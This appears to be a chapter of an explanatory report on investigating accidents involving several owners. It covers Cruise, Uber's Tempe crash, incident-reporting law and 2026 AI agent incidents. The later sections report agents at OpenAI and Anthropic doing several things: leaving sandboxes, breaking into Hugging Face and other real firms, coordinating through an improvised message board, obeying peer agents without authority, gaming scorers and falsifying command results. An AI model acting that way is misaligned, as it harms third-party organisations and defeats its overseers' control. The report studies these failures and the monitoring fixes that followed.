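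The three payments total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise told the authorities or left out, not for the impact or the dragging. Cruise separately paid the pedestrian more than $8 million, according to another press report on Koopman's list. The largest commercial consequence came in December 2024, when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. This diagnosis is more useful than blaming one employee who left a sentence out of a report, but it does not specify what to build. A finding in CAST's terms would be that no rule made anyone at Cruise responsible for telling regulators everything the company knew about a crash, and that regulators could get the recording only through the company's staff. The recommendation might be that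 a robotaxi firm deposit the complete, unedited recording with an outside custodian within hours of any injury. A regulator could check this more easily than a promise to be more open.

### Evidence that belongs to rivals

Cruise had the cameras, the software logs and the remote staff's records, and could choose to investigate itself. The Nissan's driver had left, so almost all the evidence about the Nissan, which hit the pedestrian first, came from the Cruise car that hit her next. That makes the inquiry one-sided, even if the investigators are honest. If two robotaxi firms' cars collided, each firm would hold records the other lacked, and each might want to see the other's logs before releasing its own.

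Trade secrets are one obstacle. The public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted. In 2022 Waymo persuaded a California court to stop the DMV from releasing parts of the company's permit application, including material on how its cars handle emergencies. A competitor may be able to learn how a firm's software works from a log detailed enough to explain a braking decision. Investigators can reduce this risk by having a neutral expert read both firms' logs and publish only the findings, but outsiders then cannot check the expert's work.

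Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, is harder to overcome. When a company has its lawyers conduct the investigation, it can often withhold interviews and drafts from regulators and opponents in court. Cruise published its lawyers' findings, but other companies might not. Even when findings are published, the client sets the scope of the investigation, and Koopman observes that the external reports on Cruise left out safety recommendations. Quinn Emanuel reviewed over 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but it focused mainly on how Cruise had dealt with regulators.

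The records may also disagree because the companies' clocks differ. In the invented warehouse collision, the claim from company B's forklift took 1.5 seconds to reach company A's truck. If B's clock was one second ahead of A's, the forklift's log would show the claim leaving at 12:00:01.0 and the truck's log would show it arriving at 12:00:01.5, an apparent delay of half a second. A's engineers had designed for exactly that delay, so the truck would seem to have braked badly. If B's clock was one second behind, the apparent delay would be 2.5 seconds, which is longer than B's specification allowed, so B would seem to be at fault.

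Engineers often estimate the difference between two clocks from a message and its reply, assuming that both took equally long. That assumption can hide the fault they are looking for. If B's claim took 1.5 seconds to reach the truck and the truck's acknowledgment took only 0.1 seconds, the engineers would attribute half of the 1.6-second round trip to each. At 0.8 seconds, B's slow message would appear to be within the one-second limit for a safe stop. A physical event that both machines recorded, such as the jolt of the collision, is a better reference for comparing the clocks. Tamper-evident logs would show whether anyone had altered the record, but would not correct a clock that was wrong from the start.

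Incompatible formats can also mislead investigators. One firm may keep camera images while another keeps only the labels its software assigned to objects. In the Cruise accident, investigators with only the labels would have seen a side impact and no tracked pedestrian, because her legs were visible only in the images. An agreement to share "logs" therefore has to specify raw sensor data, the software version and the clock settings.

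### Who may investigate

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) addresses part of this problem through its party system. It invites manufacturers, operators and other organisations with relevant expertise to supply technical staff and data. Lawyers and insurers may not represent them, and the Board alone decides the probable cause. Federal law keeps the Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages. The party system has long been in use, but the Board investigates only a few road crashes.

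The main weakness of the National Transportation Safety Board's party system is that the firms helping to interpret the evidence may have caused the accident, while the victims have no such role. Having several owners may reduce this weakness, because a rival's engineers have the knowledge and motive to question a self-serving reading of a log. But the firms may also jointly favour an explanation that blames a third party, such as a human driver who fled. The Board can exclude a firm that breaks the rules. It removed Tesla as a party in 2018 for publishing information about a fatal crash during the investigation, although Tesla said it had withdrawn. The Board can also subpoena records that the parties do not volunteer.

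In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for state inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Their purpose under the Act is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They have powers to enter premises and demand information, so a firm could not refuse access to its logs simply because a competitor was involved. Nobody can yet judge how well the inspectors work, because the government plans to implement the Act fully only in the second half of 2027.

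Inspectors will also have to choose their cases. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues wrote *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* when Britain had investigation branches for air, sea and rail but none for roads, where they counted about 1,700 deaths a year. They proposed that a roads branch examine collisions with several deaths and "indicative" ones, meaning those that keep recurring. For automated vehicles, there is a case for also including minor collisions, because a harmless bump may reveal how every other car running the same software would behave.

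The European Union's AI Act relies on reporting by the company that provides a system. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone died. It must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the evaluation of causes. These duties are not yet fully in effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

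The Act would not have covered a case like Cruise's, because it leaves cars mostly to the EU's separate vehicle legislation. It also fits accidents between several owners poorly. The provider's deadline depends on its finding a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. In the warehouse, A and B could each find that their own machine had met its specification and conclude in good faith that the cause lay with the other company. Requiring all owners present at an accident to report it, whatever they think of the cause, would avoid this problem but would also produce many reports about machines that had merely been nearby.

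A reporting requirement can alert an authority to an accident, but only someone who can obtain the underlying records can tell whether the report is complete. NHTSA already required crash reports in 2023, and Cruise filed two that did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Incidents involving AI agents

An AI agent leaves no physical traces like skid marks, and the text or web page that misled it may have changed by the next day. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing incident reporting is not enough to understand such cases. They distinguish three kinds of cause: those in the system, such as its training data; those in the context, such as a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads); and those in the agent's own processing, such as misunderstanding a request. These can occur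 together. For example, a buying agent might read a hidden instruction on a seller's page, mistake it for its user's request, and pay the wrong account.

To tell these causes apart, investigators would need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Ezell and colleagues recommend what incident reports should include, and what developers and deployers should keep and give investigators on request. In the buying agent's case, the user's firm might have the action log, the model's developer might have the documentation, and the seller might have the page as it appeared that day. The recommendations cover the firm and the developer but not the seller, which has no reason to keep old pages for others unless a marketplace's rules require it.

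Analysts can also compare many incidents. Walsh and Schulker examined 100 from the AI Incident Database and found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards, none of them specific to AI. The most common losses were injury and property damage, often because a machine got too close to something. Existing hazard lists from other industries should therefore be a good starting point for AI. The way unsafe commands come about may be new, but public databases contain the least information about this because most entries rely on what outsiders could observe.

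According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), incident analysis in AI safety is still at an early stage. The paper describes work by Mylius (2024), who used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. These trees could help an investigator decide what to look for, but the model can only guess at a missing handover between two companies if no report mentions it. Investigations of agents also still depend on private arrangements. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the reports came from OpenAI and outside research organisations (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Outside groups can do good work in such a case, but they see only what the company agrees to show them.

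### Should investigators leave out blame?

Leveson's handbook argues that blame undermines safety, because people who expect punishment hide information and steer the inquiry away from themselves. At the Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, cultural assessments found that staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems upwards. Blame also tends to end an inquiry early. A firm that dismisses an engineer for choosing the wrong rule may leave the next engineer with the same incomplete information and deadline.

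A further reason, according to Kroll and colleagues, is that investigators should generally assume people acted in good faith and used their best judgement with the information available. This is a sensible starting point because most accidents also harm the people who operate the system, but the evidence may overturn it. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, in its agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A blame-free inquiry is poorly suited to resolving that difference because it does not try to determine guilt.

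An account that refers only to missing feedback also raises a moral objection. The pedestrian was entitled to know whether someone had wronged her, and such an account may feel like an evasion. Companies can exploit such accounts, because a board would rather conclude that "the system failed" than that "we approved this". CAST does not excuse boards, since it requires investigators to explain how each controller at every level contributed. But investigators who avoid the word "who" entirely may make it harder for a court to identify the people responsible, and liability needs a separate process.

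Aviation commonly separates the safety inquiry from the legal one. Safety investigators take candid statements and protect them, while police and courts gather their own evidence. This separation is harder to maintain when most of the evidence is digital, because both inquiries need the same logs and company lawyers will review every file before the company releases it. When a system has several owners, the rules have to restrict how the other owners can use a statement, as well as protect it from prosecutors. Otherwise, if company A admits to the inspectors that its truck's tyres were worn, company B may use the admission in a lawsuit or a sales pitch.

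The most defensible arrangement protects honest accounts of mistakes but punishes the withholding or falsifying of evidence. Firms will say as little as they can if honest accounts aren't protected, and they can do so without consequence if withholding isn't punished. The American authorities came close to this arrangement with Cruise, fining it for its reporting and dealing with the software through a recall. However, a firm that expects billions in revenue could regard $2.1 million in fines as a reasonable price for a few weeks of silence. Cruise also lost its permits, which cost it far more.

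## What happened when AI agents entered other organisations' systems in 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face shut the agents out and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose they were. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. Three other companies later disclosed that misconfigured tests of their models had also reached real companies: Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google in September.

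OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were taking hacking tests. Developers run these tests to find out what an attacker could do with a model, so they switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests. They depend on the test environment to keep the agents away from other people's computers. The safety constraint is that an agent under test must not act on a system without its owner's consent.

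### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but the agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an internal service meant for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

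The agents formed a control structure that nobody had designed. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling each other's work, though these did not always succeed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had noted in its written reasoning that the task did not cover them. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The Norwegian drone students had sometimes confused an order with a suggestion from an equal, but in this case the sender had no authority to give the order.

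Ashby's conditions for control include feedback, which Hugging Face had, and the means to act, which OpenAI had. Hugging Face could see the intrusion and close its own systems, but it could not stop agents running on someone else's computers. OpenAI could have stopped all the agents, but it did not know where they had gone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face about the attack, but as a customer worried about its own data.

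OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, for unusual activity inside its research systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, according to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI (2026) said it was notifying the owners.

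Safety filters also hindered the victim's investigation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an openly available model on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI had turned off the equivalent filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

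Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, but most of the activity had already died down. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but does not know which.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI had evidence of the problem before July. In late May, one of its teams observed an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. That month, agents in an unrelated training run also used other people's access tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the later attack.

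On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were passing messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the software service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, repaired the weakness the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different weakness, regained access to the internet and set up a new message board.

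OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. They therefore treated a problem of agents acting together as a fault in one piece of software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

One company employed the people who saw the messages in May, the staff who let the test continue in June and the leaders who restarted testing in July, so separate ownership does not explain this part of the accident. The company had full authority over the agents throughout, but the information did not reach the people using that authority. Separate ownership did make the consequences worse, because Hugging Face had no way of knowing that another firm's agents were behaving like this.

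### What the August reports say about causes

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. It also blamed three failures of its own: it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests, the programs that monitor agents' written reasoning did not run on these tests, and staff did not escalate early warning signs.

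Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's developers, who are outside OpenAI, estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires. OpenAI gave the agents very large budgets for these tasks, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

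The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they had also read the benchmark's published paper and expected the scorer to reject answers not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers at once and passed. They had taken their process model of the test from another organisation's paper, and it was wrong for OpenAI's version.

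The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. Developers could hide the answers better, but that would not have been enough if the agents were trying to defeat a scorer rather than just find answers. In that case, a truthful description of the scoring might only have let them cheat sooner, without leaving the sandbox. The more basic need is a task that an agent can abandon without being worse off.

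METR's evidence is unusually detailed, but OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

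The records are also in some doubt. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained command results that agents had falsified, although every case it found was a small, obvious test. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), one of the investigators adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

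### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. All six involved an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests.

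In four runs, the fictional company that Irregular chose as the target shared its name with a real website. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model was not targeting, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. In the sixth run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

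Responsibility for containing the models was split between Irregular and Anthropic. Irregular supplied the environment, and Anthropic used a prompt to tell the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for its target. Anthropic says neither company knew the internet connection was open, and attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between them. It concedes that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

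Anthropic clearly relied on Irregular to provide an environment that matched its prompt. It is unclear from Anthropic's disclosure whether Irregular expected Anthropic to check the connection or thought Anthropic wanted one. An investigator would need to see what the companies wrote to each other before the tests began. Irregular was also conducting its own investigation.

The table sets out what each party could do and what it knew.

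| Party | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know where they had gone | Anthropic could stop the tests but believed they were offline |
| Outside evaluator | None ran the test; METR and Redwood investigated afterwards | Irregular supplied the environment and did not know it was connected |
| Organisation entered | Hugging Face saw the agents but did not know whose they were | The two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing |
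| Government | Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement | A congressional office questioned Anthropic afterwards |

Governments appear only after the event in both columns. They had no feedback from either test while it was running.

### How long it took to find out

In another case, agents gained access to the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. Nobody told the government until 10 September.

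| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in begins, 11 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out, 13 July | 2 days |
| Hugging Face | Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI links it to its agents and tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's earlier warning | A team sees the message board, late May | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | About 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | Access, April | Anthropic finds it, 23–24 July | About 3 months |
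| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic has identified all three, 24 July | Anthropic sends notifications, 27 July | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | Access, 18 June | Government learns of it, 10 September | 84 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic told the affected organisations fairly quickly once they knew what their agents had done. Most of the delay came before then. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair inference, since the incidents had gone unnoticed for three months, although no one can know whether a later routine check would have found them.

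For the Medicare portal, an analyst would have to divide the 84 days into the time before the agents' owner noticed and the time the owner then took to tell the government. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, and a duty to report would shorten the second.

Hugging Face found out fastest because it detected the attack itself. Smaller organisations may not have staff on call at a weekend or an AI system sorting their security alerts. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so a developer cannot count on the victim to provide the feedback it lacks.

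### Was it a misconfiguration?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three incidents to "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". A month earlier, the company had described a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The two descriptions are compatible, but the later one places the fault in another organisation's component.

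Misconfiguration is a partly correct explanation that locates the fault in a single component. The machines had a connection they should not have had, and closing it would have prevented all three incidents. But a setting is wrong only if it departs from a specification, and the companies seem to have understood their agreement differently. The network carried traffic as its settings allowed, and Anthropic's prompt reached the model as written. The hazard came from the combination of a connected machine and a statement that it was offline.

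A control-structure finding would be that neither company confirmed, from inside the test machine, that the machine could not reach the internet before a test began. Both could have done so, which makes the check a boundary area in Leplat's sense. The change would be to assign the check to one company and give the other the right to see the result. Someone could verify this from the test records. The check would also catch a connection that opened for a different reason, such as a software update.

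Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed misconfigured tests in the same summer, so one careless technician is unlikely to explain them all. Leveson's distinction between events and systemic factors applies here. An investigator would check whether the three developers shared an evaluator, a standard set-up or a habit of leaving the final check to someone else, because each would need a different remedy.

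The Hugging Face attack began with real component faults, since the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another supplier's software. Repairing such flaws one at a time helps little. In July, OpenAI fixed the route it knew about, but agents found another within about a day of the restart. No controller enforced the constraint that agents in separate tests must not work together, so each repair closed only one way of violating it.

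### The agents' own conduct

In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). The models had instructions to break into a target and false information about where they were. On this view, an agent that attacks a real company while its process model represents a simulation is like the Tupolev software, which kept the thrust reversers shut because it registered the aircraft as still flying.

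All four Opus 4.7 runs eventually recorded in their reasoning that the company was real, but none stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and never returned to the question. The research model stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic warns against drawing much from these differences, because the models faced different tasks and the comparison was not controlled.

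A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides better evidence. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions, so a misunderstanding about the connection could not explain them. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", which is hard to reconcile with treating the model's conduct as a minor factor.

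OpenAI's agents had clearer instructions. Their task allowed them to use only one specified weakness, and they often noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task's scope. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents on the message board at the time joined the attack anyway. A few refused, and one rejected another agent's proposal to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access. These agents were in the same faulty environment as those that took part, so the environment alone cannot explain what each agent did.

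The agents' conduct was therefore a cause in its own right, but it also had a controller, the developer. OpenAI found that agents had received rewards in training for probing systems outside their tasks, and that this behaviour increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training is a control loop in which the developer's scoring is the command, and here the scoring favoured behaviour the developer wanted to prevent. A tendency that grows during training will be present in later situations too, even if this incident was, as OpenAI says, an outlier resulting from a rare combination of events.

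A model's surroundings still strongly affect its behaviour. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the infrastructure around a task could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software from its public products. The result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. If it holds, part of the conduct resulted from OpenAI's decision to test without those safeguards. Prevention requires both better training to reduce the tendency and checks to find and close open network connections, because neither measure alone addresses both problems.

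### What the developers changed

Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some AI training for two weeks and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI also shut down the research model behind most of the attack and restricted access to its files.

OpenAI's monitoring programs now alert researchers and security staff to dangerous actions. Under its most specific new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They therefore need a reason to continue a test, whereas the June test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also setting out which teams must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

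OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a different one. An alert would also have helped only if the responders had acted on it. OpenAI is working on software that automatically ends a test if nobody responds to an alert.

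OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. Anthropic has added a pre-release test in which the environment is misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution. The test recreates the conditions of the summer's incidents and measures whether the model stops. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned new rules for outside testers.

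The rules for outside testers address the boundary between Anthropic and companies such as Irregular. Most of the other changes strengthen control within a single developer, which already had full authority over its own systems. The organisations that agents enter gain less. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work, which may help with the next investigation. But under OpenAI's new response plan, it notifies affected parties only "where appropriate", and OpenAI decides when that is. Unless a law or contract requires otherwise, a company that has not noticed an intrusion still depends on the agents' owner to find it and choose to disclose it.

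## Who answers for an accident that no single party caused?

OpenAI established within nine days that the agents inside Hugging Face's systems were its own. Knowing who owns a machine does not fully settle who is responsible, because "responsible" can refer to whoever caused the harm, was supposed to prevent it, deserves blame, or has to pay, and these can be different parties. An accountability gap exists when a person or machine has done harm and nobody can fairly or practically make any party answer for it.

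### Four kinds of responsibility

*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) uses a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate the meanings of "responsibility". Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, and both people and machines can have it. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job or position. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. Legal responsibility usually means being liable to pay compensation, obey an order or be punished.

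Suppose researchers publish a database of more than 100,000 pictures of road signs, some of them mislabelled, and never expect anyone to use it in a safety-critical system. A carmaker's engineers train a driverless car on the pictures, and the car misses a stop sign. The researchers contributed to the crash, but Ryan Conmy and colleagues suggest we might instead blame the engineers, who chose an unsuitable source. The carmaker may still be legally liable, even if nobody there was careless.

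The collision between the truck and the forklift at the warehouse junction shows how a company can bear one of these kinds of responsibility without clearly bearing the others. Companies A and B both contributed to the collision, but neither had the job of keeping the message delay under one second. It is therefore hard to say which of them neglected a duty, and harder to blame either.

### The crash in Tempe

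On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

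The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers routinely encountered them.

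The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in case the prediction was wrong, and it gave Vasquez no warning during that second. It then sounded an alarm and planned to slow the car gradually, because Uber had ruled out hard braking unless it could prevent the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and both systems would have sent commands to the same brakes, which had no way to rank them. In Leplat's terms, the brakes were an overlap area. The companies avoided these conflicts by having Volvo's system switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, but Uber did not replace all of that system's functions.

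Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its braking system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the system's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 miles per hour, roughly the car's speed at the time. Still, by December 2018 Uber had changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority. The companies could presumably have done this before the crash.

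Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again from six seconds until one second before the impact. Investigators found that she had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for at least the last 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She would therefore have had more time than *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, implies when it asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly.

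Uber had made inattention more likely. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it closely, which safety researchers call automation complacency. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber therefore had evidence that its main safeguard was unreliable before one of its cars killed anyone.

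Arizona required little of companies testing autonomous cars. Under the governor's 2015 order, they could test without applying for permission, as long as someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies testing cars with no one on board. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reports that Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its limited regulation, after California revoked its licences.

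### The safety board's findings and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Seven of the report's 19 findings are criticisms of Uber's decisions, and two concern Vasquez's inattention. The board investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame.

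The criminal process went differently. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the rest of the case to Maricopa, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on 28 July 2023 (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Maricopa County Superior Court put her on supervised probation for three years (*Sentencing Order*, 2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), so no civil court examined its conduct either.

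Ryan Conmy and colleagues compared these outcomes with the NTSB's findings. For each of 17 items from the report, they recorded which party's role it concerned, that party's duties, whether the item contributed to the death, and any legal consequences. They marked 11 as definite contributions.

| Party | Contributions | Specific legal duty identified | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 6 | None | No charge; private settlement |
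| Safety driver | 1 | Possibly | Convicted of endangerment |
| Pedestrian | 1 | Not to cross there | None |
| Regulators and lawmakers | 3 | None identified | None |

The criminal courts therefore dealt with one contribution out of 11. This count does not measure blame. Ryan Conmy and colleagues deliberately did not weigh the items, and the NTSB could have described Uber's conduct in more or fewer findings. The column on duties is more informative. Uber made several decisions that added to the danger, but the study found no specific legal duty that any of them broke. Vasquez, by contrast, had a clear job, and Uber had recorded her failing to do it.

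Volvo does not appear in the table. The NTSB attributed the loss of emergency braking to Uber alone, although Volvo had enabled the arrangement and built the brakes, which could not prioritize one command over another. The attribution is probably fair, since Uber decided to test on public roads without a full replacement for the emergency braking. But it also means that the one part of the accident the two companies arranged together received the least attention as a shared decision.

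The study also tested a bow-tie diagram, a common safety tool that places a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the protective barriers in between. The analyst can label each barrier with the party responsible for it. Most of the barriers belonged to Uber. Regulators did not appear because analysts normally draw only the barriers that exist, and Arizona had no regulatory barrier. Pressure from Uber's directors was also missing. An engineer who used such a diagram to assign responsibility in advance would have left out several parties that the NTSB later criticised.

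Vasquez was the only party convicted, but causation cannot explain why she faced a criminal charge and Uber did not. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had followed the explicit rule she broke, if Uber had kept Volvo's braking active, or if Uber's software had kept the record of Herzberg's movements. Uber reported that a later version of the software, in a simulation of the crash, began to brake more than four seconds before the impact and avoided it. There may be a good reason for charging only Vasquez, such as the difficulty of proving a crime by a company. Polk gave none in her letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether she thought Uber had acted acceptably or only that its conduct fitted no crime.

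### Many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave one explanation of accountability gaps, which he called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone equally. He argued for judging each official by what that person caused, knew and was free to do.

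In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others were the habit of treating software bugs as inevitable, the ease of blaming the computer, and software companies' practice of claiming ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning adds new difficulties to each barrier. On the barrier of bugs, Ryan Conmy and colleagues reply that bugs are a poor excuse in systems where lives are at stake, because the engineers have a duty to reduce bugs and their effects, and to document how they did so.

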